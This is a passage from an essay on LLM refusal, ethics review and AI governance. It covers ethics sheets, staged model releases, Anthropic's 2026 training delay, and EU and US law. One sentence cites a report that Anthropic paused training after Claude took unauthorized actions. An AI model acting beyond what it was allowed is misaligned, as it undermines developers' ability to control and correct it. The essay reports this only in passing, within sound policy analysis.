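4. So the protests spread the companies' story and make the companies stronger.

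Luccioni and LaCroix show how a company can benefit when LLMs and other programs are all called "AI". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in 2026 that the world would use a lot more fossil fuel for some years, but that anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI". The programs most useful in climate research are mainly small predictive ones, but by using the same name for both, Huang could credit LLMs with the benefits of the small programs.

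The first two steps are convincing. The last is a claim about the effects of protest, which Luccioni and LaCroix do not measure. Some of their own examples are evidence against it. San Francisco, New York state and Thailand all paused data centre construction as the public pushed back. Opponents of a data centre have a clear target, which fits the paper's advice, but muddled slogans elsewhere evidently didn't stop them from winning these pauses.

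The argument is also much weaker against people who refuse only LLMs. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that the term "AI" has never named a coherent set of technologies. Balaam (2025) says in the first sentence of *Why I Don't Use AI* that "AI" there means large language models. Refusing LLMs is a reasonably definite policy, whereas refusing everything sold as AI would mean refusing programs that predict protein shapes.

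Luccioni and LaCroix recommend naming the exact tool under discussion, applying existing laws on negligence and consumer protection, passing new laws for particular uses, and making companies disclose how much energy and labour their systems use. Anyone judging systems case by case depends on that disclosure. If a company won't say what text it used or how much energy a model takes, the person judging has to decide what to assume, and someone who assumes the worst will end up refusing most commercial chatbots.

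### In defence of ordinary use

Sean Goedecke, who uses AI and works for a company that builds AI tools, answers common objections to using AI in *Is using AI wrong?*, an essay from the time of GPT-4o. Goedecke argues that asking a chatbot how to learn statistics isn't plagiarism, because a plagiarist presents someone else's work as their own. The essay also defends training on books: people may read a book and explain its ideas to others, so it is hard to see why a model may not. But Goedecke concedes that readers with a free chatbot have less reason to buy the book, and that it seems unfair for OpenAI to build a business on experts' books and then destroy the experts' livelihoods. Goedecke calls this unfair rather than theft, whereas *AI Art is Theft* (Goetze, 2024) argues that image generators do involve an unethical kind of labour theft.

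Goedecke calls the environmental objection "parasitic" on other objections, because people who thought AI as worthwhile as cancer research would accept its energy use. He notes that a hamburger takes at least 2,000 litres of water, which is 4,000 times the exaggerated half-litre that critics attributed to a ChatGPT question. He is right that AI's benefits affect whether its emissions are justified, but those benefits don't reduce the damage the emissions do.

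Critics worry that people who use language models lose skills. Goedecke answers that Plato said the same about writing, and that asking models questions feels like learning faster than ever. Such feelings can be mistaken. Luccioni and LaCroix cite an experiment from early 2025 in which programmers expected AI tools to make them 24% faster but took 19% longer. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is out of date. But the programmers' misjudgment of their own work is a reason to ask, as Bender and Muldowney do, how careful users know that they are safe.

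*Against Vibes Part 2*, by William Bowman, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, defends use but is much more hostile to the industry. Bowman considers the objections about resources, copyright, poor output and jobs, and concludes that none of them creates a duty not to use a model. In Bowman's view, the harm comes from the AI industry, and people do have a duty to deny that industry power. Bowman tries to do so by teaching, working on university policy and largely refusing to pay, but doubts that even a worldwide boycott would weaken the industry, because investors and lenders keep it going rather than subscribers. This overlooks that investors put their money in because they expect customers, and a company can show them its user numbers even if it loses money on every user.

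### Can anyone separate the faults from the models?

A person who refuses every LLM without examining it has to assume that the faults of today's models are inherent in LLMs. If that is true, inspecting a new model is pointless, because it will have the same faults. People who judge case by case deny that the faults are inherent.

An article published by the American Association of University Professors comes close to stating this premise when it calls the core of generative AI "incompatible with academic integrity". But its evidence is that companies have not answered questions about how they got their training data, and a developer could train the same kind of model on other data. Trip Venturella did so with Mr. Chatterbox, a language model trained only on out-of-copyright text from the British Library that runs on an ordinary personal computer. The programmer Simon Willison describes it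 as ethically trained but weak.

A more plausible premise is that nobody can yet build a model good enough to replace the leading chatbots without the same faults. Such a model seems to need more text than writers have licensed and more money than most public bodies will spend. This premise is roughly true in late 2026, but it depends on the current market, which a new copyright law or a well-funded public project could change.

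Suppose a charity helps speakers of a minority language deal with official letters. It could use a commercial chatbot, run an openly documented model such as the smaller version of Switzerland's Apertus on its own computer, or use a small translation model that speakers of the language built from their own texts.

| | Commercial chatbot | Open model run locally | Speakers' translation model |
|---|---|---|---|
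| Did the writers agree? | Mostly not | Site owners could opt out | Yes |
| Energy | Large training run, then data centres | Large training run, then one computer | Little |
| Who gains money or power? | A large AI company | No large company | The speakers |
| Verdict if one refuses all LLMs | No | No | No objection |
| Verdict if one judges each system | Depends on the letter | Probably yes | Yes, if it translates well |

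People on both sides might reject the commercial chatbot. Someone who judges each system could allow it for an urgent eviction notice that nobody can read but reject it for routine post, partly because using it would send private details from the letters outside the building.

A general refusal is hardest to defend when the charity runs a model on its own computer. The charity pays no AI company, and its letters stay on that computer. The model may also use little energy. In *Letter to the Editor* (Brown and Balaam, 2026), Silas Brown cites a finding that a model with 8 billion parameters used less than 2% of the energy of one with 405 billion. A single computer is less efficient than a busy server, but the savings from using a much smaller model would probably more than make up for that. The objection about consent remains, and a volunteer has to check each translation and take responsibility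 for it. A refuser could add that every acceptable model makes the others look more acceptable, as Huang's remark shows. That is a good reason for the charity to say exactly which model it uses and why, but not to leave the letters untranslated.

The speakers' model is not an LLM, so only a refusal of everything sold as AI would cover it, and the objections about data, energy and ownership give little reason to refuse so broadly. Even Balaam told Brown that he would have more hope for the technology if it were a grass-roots movement. But few communities have enough text to train a good translator from nothing, and many would start by adapting a large multilingual model. Their translator would then depend partly on web text that nobody had permission to use. A strict refuser would have to reject it, while someone judging the case would ask how much worse the translations would be without the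 borrowed model, and whether the speakers mind.

### Using something that should not have been built

Believing that a system should not have been built does not by itself imply that nobody should use it. A villager who opposed a dam may still drink from the reservoir, because going thirsty will not bring back the flooded valley. Likewise, someone who refuses to use a language model because of how it was made needs a further reason.

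One possible reason to refuse all large language models is where the money goes. Watts Martin (2026), in *AI’s chicken sandwich problem*, won't eat at the American chain Chick-fil-A because of what the company does with its money, although the sandwich itself isn't anti-gay. Martin suspects that the same reasoning rules out all the big chatbots. This is a good reason not to pay for a subscription, since the money could help train the next model. It is a weaker reason to avoid a free account, and gives almost no reason to avoid a model that somebody has already downloaded.

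One customer's money makes little difference, and *Rainy Day Thoughts on AI* (2026), an essay by another laid-off technology worker, calls individual refusal "righteous but ineffective". The writer doesn't expect people to suddenly stop using AI, just as they wouldn't suddenly stop smoking, and would rather see courts hold AI companies liable. But smoking did decline in many countries over decades, helped by taxes and bans as well as individual decisions to quit.

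Another possible reason is that some things are tainted by how they came about. In a LessWrong discussion, *how should one feel morally about using chatbots*, the writer imagines a restaurant whose owner has killed a family. Most people would not eat there, even if staying away changed nothing. Thomas Kwa replied that ChatGPT's makers were reckless, not malicious, and another reader answered that people would also avoid a reckless killer's restaurant. That is probably true, but if the owner went to prison and a neighbour took over the kitchen, many customers would come back, because they had objected to the owner. The comparison therefore counts more against buying from OpenAI than against running an open model.

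*The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan* examines a more general principle, that people who benefit from an injustice should give up the benefit or transfer it to others. For a chatbot user, this could mean paying the writers whose work trained the chatbot. Bray's royalty scheme would pay them, whereas refusing to use the chatbot only gives up the benefit.

Artists can also refuse to supply data. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists who reject generative AI, reports that some took their art off searchable platforms. This refusal follows much more directly from the belief that nobody should build such systems, because the artist declines to help build the next one.

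The further reason must also be strong enough to justify refusing in the particular case. A clinician in Nairobi may think that OpenAI should never have trained GPT-4o and still let it check a baby's notes for a missed heart defect. To justify refusing, the clinician would have to believe that paying OpenAI a few cents does more harm than the missed diagnosis, or that accepting the company's help is wrong no matter what harm that help prevents.

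## Who decides, and how systems have been withheld

The clinician in Nairobi can decide only whether to use GPT-4o, because other people have already decided to train it, sell it and install it in the clinic. In their 2020 paper on prison-term prediction, Leins and colleagues asked who should make such decisions in NLP, and on what basis. The conference that published the sentencing program in 2019 had rules on anonymity, originality and duplicate submissions, but none that allowed a reviewer to object that nobody should have done the research.

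Leins and colleagues left both questions largely open, but they looked at how biologists had faced them. The Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier had found a way to make a strain of bird flu spread between ferrets, which raised the fear that it could spread between people. Under an existing law, the Dutch government made him apply for an export licence before he published, and later granted it. Leins and colleagues noted that export controls did not cover algorithms in 2020.

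### Who has a claim to decide

Researchers can stop a project with the least wasted work, since they may have spent only an afternoon on the idea. But they are judging their own work, and their careers depend on publishing. Reviewers have less at stake, but they see a paper only after the researchers have built the system and perhaps put it online, so rejecting the paper does not stop the system.

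Companies have the authority to stop a deployment and usually know most about the system, including test results that no outsider has seen, but they lose money by stopping it. The people a system will affect know its setting better than the developers do and will have to live with its mistakes. However, they may be hard to find, and they may disagree, as speakers of an endangered language can about a chatbot. A legislature can bind every company at once, which is the surest remedy for the unilateralist's curse. But it acts slowly, and its own government may be a customer and so unlikely to seek a ban, as when an interior ministry wants dialect-recognition software for asylum interviews.

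It seems reasonable to give the most say to people who bear the risk and cannot avoid it. A university may decide whether to buy a writing assistant, since students who dislike it can ignore it. Prisoners have no such choice about software that monitors every call, so somebody who represents them should have a say before the prison signs the contract. If the danger extends to people who have never heard of the system, as with a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, only a government can claim to act for all of them.

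*Case Study* tests four NLP cases against two duty-based principles. Roughly, the first requires that a person's reasons for acting would still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acted on them, and the second requires that the action respect people's autonomy, mainly by getting their informed consent. *How Good Is NLP?* (2021) recommends judging a project by its outcomes, by duties and by what a person of good character would do. When these standards conflict, it favours projects that do fairly well on all three and rejects any that are completely unacceptable on one. By that rule, a charity could not scan people's posts to find closeted gay teenagers who need support, however many it helped, because none of them agreed to it. The rule is cautious, but any one theory can rule out a project, so the decision depends heavily on which theories the judges include.

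### Procedures that can end in "no"

Bender and colleagues recommended holding a pre-mortem before a project starts. In this method, devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, team members imagine that the project has failed, and each writes down why alone before the group discusses it, so that a junior engineer doesn't have to be the first to contradict the manager. If the team finds a serious cause of failure that it cannot prevent, it should drop the project. The team also needs to imagine that the product works perfectly and people wish it didn't exist, because "failure" suggests a product that works badly. Asked why their project had failed, the engineers in the mulching satire would probably have listed drone crashes.

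In value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s onward, a team lists everyone a system will affect, including people who never use it, and works out which of their values are at stake. The team then interviews or observes those people and checks how particular technical features would support or damage those values. A conflict that no design can resolve is a reason not to build the system. In practice, designers will usually look for another feature to resolve it, because their job is to design.

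Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheets for AI Tasks*, proposed writing an ethics sheet for a task before anyone builds a system. Like a survey article, the sheet collects what researchers know about the ethics of a whole task, such as recognising emotions in text, for anyone thinking of working on it. Documents that describe a finished dataset or model come too late to inform that decision, and their writers have a motive to make the work look good.

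Mohammad's template for a sheet lists 50 considerations covering task design, data, method, evaluation, privacy and social groups. They include who benefits from automating the task and what harm a system does when it works as designed. Mohammad expects that a team will sometimes choose not to build for a particular setting, but a sheet mostly describes trade-offs and leaves the choice to the reader. Mohammad thinks it is better to have several rival sheets for each task, partly because large community efforts tend to include only ideas that do not threaten existing power.

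### A mood score for employees

Mohammad's running example is emotion recognition. Suppose a software firm proposes a program that reads a company's internal chat messages and gives every employee a weekly mood score, so that managers can help unhappy staff before they resign. Its team works through the template before writing any code.

A message can reveal the emotion its writer wants to convey, but the proposed program is supposed to detect the writer's actual state of mind. Mohammad considers that framing especially problematic because it is unreliable and intrusive. People at work, for example, often write "no problem!" when there is a problem.

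The template's next question is why anyone should automate this. Staff would benefit if managers responded to the scores by lightening workloads. But managers could also use the scores to decide whom to promote. Because employees would get no matching scores for their managers, the program would give more power to people who already have it. Another question in the template is whether the prediction needs to be about individuals, since a company could learn that the night shift is miserable from an average for the whole shift.

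The training data are another reason for doubt. The team would probably train the program on public posts that paid workers had labelled by emotion, and office chat is different. Two labellers may reasonably disagree about whether "fine." is angry. People who write tersely, or in their second language, may get low scores because of their style.

Then the team estimates how the program would perform. Suppose 50 of the company's 1,000 employees are thinking of leaving. If the program catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, it flags 40 people correctly and 95 wrongly, so about seven in ten flags are mistakes. The template also includes a question about how people could contest a prediction. An employee who says "I'm not unhappy" has only their own word as evidence, and the program's prediction already contradicts it.

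Better software would reduce the 95 mistakes, but the 40 correct flags would still reveal to the manager that employees are thinking of leaving, which those employees have chosen not to share. Once staff know about the program, they will write more guardedly, and the company will lose some of the honest conversation it was hoping to measure. Mohammad advises caution about any use that affects someone's health, livelihood or freedom unless there is a clear case for it. An anonymous survey would provide most of the benefit, so there is no clear case for the mood score, and the team should not build it.

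A team that badly wanted the contract could fill in the same template, promise to train the managers, and go ahead. Mohammad also lists this danger, as "ethics washing". The procedure improves the decision only if someone who does not profit from the sale, such as a union representative, can see the answers and has the power to act on them.

### Ethics review at conferences

NLP conferences gave reviewers some of that power in 2020. EMNLP, which had published the sentencing program a year earlier, asked authors to discuss any ethical issues in their papers. It also reserved the right to reject papers that broke the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics or dealt inadequately with legitimate concerns. Leins and colleagues welcomed the policy but pointed out that the code is deliberately abstract. Two honest reviewers could both cite "avoid harm", one to reject a sentencing program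 and the other to accept it as a check on erratic judges.

Leins and colleagues also doubted that the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main society, should act as an ethical gatekeeper or had the resources to do so. They saw a better case for requiring a description of every new dataset, and suggested that a structured risk assessment could accompany each release of code or a model. Since then, several NLP conferences have set up ethics committees, which can make a paper's acceptance conditional on changes or recommend rejection.

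Nobody seems to have counted how many NLP papers these committees have stopped. The best-known figure comes from NeurIPS, a general machine learning conference, which introduced ethics review in 2020 and rejected four papers on ethical grounds out of more than 9,000 submissions. Review appears to change projects far more often than it ends them. When Stanford University made ethics review a condition of some AI research grants, more than half of the researchers who answered a survey said it had influenced their project's design.

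A low number of rejections could mean that reviewers are too lenient or that researchers who expect a rejection never submit, and the figures don't show which. Rejection also comes too late to prevent much. If EMNLP had rejected the sentencing paper, the researchers could still have published the program and dataset on their own website the same day.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is unclear, whether a system stays in use depends on who has to prove their case. For example, the Nairobi trial of AI Consult left it uncertain whether the program reduces treatment failures. The clinics would have to switch it off if they had to prove that it does, but they could keep it if its opponents had to prove that it harms patients, because the opponents couldn't prove that either.

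The case for making builders prove that their systems do good is that they have the evidence, or could collect it, and they earn the profits. An employee cannot test the mood-score program before the company buys it. Some harms also can't be undone, since nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

Defenders reply that people are normally free to make things without first proving that the world needs them. Few people could have proved in advance that the spelling checker was worth having. Proof is also expensive, so a strict rule requiring it would favour large companies over a village that wants its own translator. Defenders also deny that doing nothing is neutral. Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "not building the technology deprives humanity of benefits" or leaves AI to authoritarian powers, though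 building it too fast is reckless. That claim concerns AI as a whole, and humanity can have AI without every particular system, so it does not excuse a builder from showing that a given system is worth having.

The burden of proof should probably depend on the use. If a system is easy to stop using and its mistakes are easy to correct, objectors should have to show harm. If it affects someone's liberty, livelihood or health and that person cannot opt out, the builder should have to show benefit. A limited trial with a stopping rule is often the best way to get evidence for either side, but approving a trial should not count as approving wider deployment.

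LLMs fit this scheme badly because nobody can list all their uses, and a developer cannot prove the benefit of uses that don't exist yet. It is more practical to ask the developer to show that the model itself is not dangerous, and whoever deploys it in a school or a court to show that it does some good there.

### GPT-2, Galactica and a cloned voice

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would adapt the full model to produce propaganda and other deceptive text. Many researchers reacted badly, and some accused the company of using the danger to create hype. According to Leins and colleagues, this backlash led OpenAI to release larger versions in stages over nine months. During that time it studied the effects with other organisations and found minimal evidence of misuse, and it published the full model in November.

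The lack of misuse might mean that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, or that the delay had prevented misuse. The delay probably prevented little, because two young computer scientists announced in August 2019 that they had built a model of the same size with about $50,000 worth of computing. GPT-2 was also too weak to be much use to a propagandist. Still, the staged release gave outsiders time to work on detecting synthetic text before the strongest version came out. Leins and colleagues praised the effort but added that it was voluntary and that not every organisation could afford it.

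On 15 November 2022, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, an LLM trained on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other documents, and withdrew it three days later. Meta had promoted it as a tool for summarising research and writing scientific articles. Users soon got it to write confidently worded nonsense in the style of an encyclopedia, such as an article on bears living in space, and scientists warned that it invented references. The team thanked people for their feedback and said it was pausing the demo for now, while Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, complained that critics had spoiled the fun by misusing it.

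Galactica's critics objected, much as the 2021 paper had, that readers would trust fluent text for which nobody was accountable. Meta took down the public demo within days but left the model available to researchers. On 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also invented references but stayed online and became more popular. Meta's withdrawal had therefore kept the public from using a misleading tool for only about two weeks.

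OpenAI has also held back a system that clones voices. In March 2024 it described Voice Engine, which can imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording, and said it would let only a small group of partners use it. Partners had to get the original speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. The company cited the risk of impersonation, especially in an election year. That January, voters in New Hampshire had received calls in which a fake version of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in a primary. A year after the announcement, OpenAI had still not made the tool generally available.

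Doctors at one partner organisation used Voice Engine to give a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour something like her old voice, based on a video she had made for a school project. Because OpenAI restricted access, other patients who might have benefited could only get voice cloning from other companies, which were already selling it to the public. Fraudsters could use those companies too, so the restriction prevented fraud with OpenAI's own tool but probably did little to reduce fraud overall. Working with partners was still better than a flat refusal, because it allowed a use with a clear benefit and a consenting speaker.

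### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said the delay was meant to help protect the model's weights, the parameters that a thief would need to run a copy, and to improve its alignment, which means making it behave as its developers intend. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), no security incident prompted the delay.

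Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports three further measures by Anthropic. The company has paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones, until it improves the programs that detect misuse. It will wait 14 days after training each such model before using it in research to improve later models. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

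Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes how the company had already stopped some training earlier in the year because of incidents. Yet in February 2026 Anthropic had dropped a promise to stop training models that crossed certain danger thresholds. PC Gamer quotes its reasoning, a form of the replaceability argument, that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones went ahead. By November, however, the company had found that it could pause for at least six weeks.

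Some critics doubt AI companies' motives. Fortune (2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as competing to look the most concerned about safety without slowing down enough to lose customers. In October, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticised a leaked draft law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim thought the draft would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is now, and that it put business interests first.

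The delay also came at a convenient time. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion. But investors already knew that training was behind schedule. *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a delay, probably the same one, in its prospectus, where it also warned that safety measures might reduce revenue. A company can want both safety and a good reputation, and its motive matters mostly for predicting what it will do when a pause costs more.

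Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since Anthropic's other research continues. The 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming period of rapid progress. However, Anthropic's stated purpose for the training delay was to secure and align one model, which the estimate does not measure. The delay will have achieved part of that purpose if the weights are harder to steal in January than they were in November.

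Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues that developers can make the risks very small by building carefully. He thinks a careful leading company can raise the others to its standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that a leading company also pushes the others to go faster, and that its influence on their standards doesn't justify the added speed when even the best company's standards are "woefully inadequate".

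Neither of them discusses the objections raised in 2021. Anthropic still means to train the model, so for someone who objects to its training text or electricity use, the delay only postpones the problem.

### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act has banned eight practices since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These bans are the closest legal equivalent to a rule that certain systems should not exist. A company cannot avoid a ban by showing that its product is accurate or popular. But several of the bans concern faces and other bodily data, and the rest apply to text to varying degrees.

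The bans on systems that manipulate people or exploit their age, disability or poverty can apply to chatbots, since a prohibited system may work entirely through text. The regulator has to show that the system seriously distorts people's behaviour and causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. A companion chatbot that pressed a lonely child to cut off friends might qualify, but one that is only hard to stop using probably would not. The ban on social scoring can also cover a program that rates people by their posts, if the rating leads to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life.

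The Act forbids using only a profile or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime, whatever data the program uses. It does not forbid predicting the prison term of someone already convicted. The Act classifies software that helps a court apply the law as high-risk, so such software must meet requirements including those on data quality and human oversight.

The bans can be narrow, as the mood score shows. Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, but the European Commission's guidelines limit this ban to inferences from biometric data, which come from a person's body or physical behaviour. An employer may not judge staff's moods from their voices or typing rhythm, but the ban does not cover the words they type. The ban on using biometric data to guess someone's race, politics or sexual orientation likewise does not cover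 a program that guesses them from writing style. Tatman's category detectors mostly work this way. Data protection law restricts the processing of sensitive personal information, so it may still stop such a program.

The distinction is hard to justify. An employee has as much reason to keep a feeling private when a program infers it from a sentence as when it infers it from a tone of voice. One defence is that a ban on inferring emotions from words could also prohibit harmless software, such as a program that sorts complaints by how angry they sound. Legislators could avoid that by banning the inference only when an employer or school makes it about its own staff or pupils.

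The mood score would still count as high-risk if the employer used it to evaluate staff. In Germany, a works council elected by employees also has a legal right to take part in decisions about technology that monitors staff, so the employer cannot simply introduce the program over the council's objection. This gives affected people much of the power that an ethics sheet alone does not give them.

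### American proposals to block a model

The United States has no comparable federal list of forbidden uses. Its 2026 proposals concern the most capable models, regardless of how people use them. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. The bill's requirements include independent audits and reports of serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

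Stronger proposals followed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two newer texts, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what a developer has to do:

| Proposal | Before release | Who tests | Status on 4 December 2026 |
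|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block a dangerous model | Independent organisations | Not law |
| MONITOR Act | The developer needs approval | Independent organisations | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | The model must meet government standards | Government evaluators inside the company | Discussion draft, with one Republican backer |

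The MONITOR Act would put the burden of proof on the builder, who could not release a model until the government approved it. Amodei's proposal puts more of the burden on the government, which could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, but only through a defined administrative process. Lifland supports giving the government this power, though the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid disputed judgements. He still prefers government control to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

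The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities, which could delay models that no one has yet shown to be dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but object to its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the act in January 2027, those measures would not apply until the middle of 2028.
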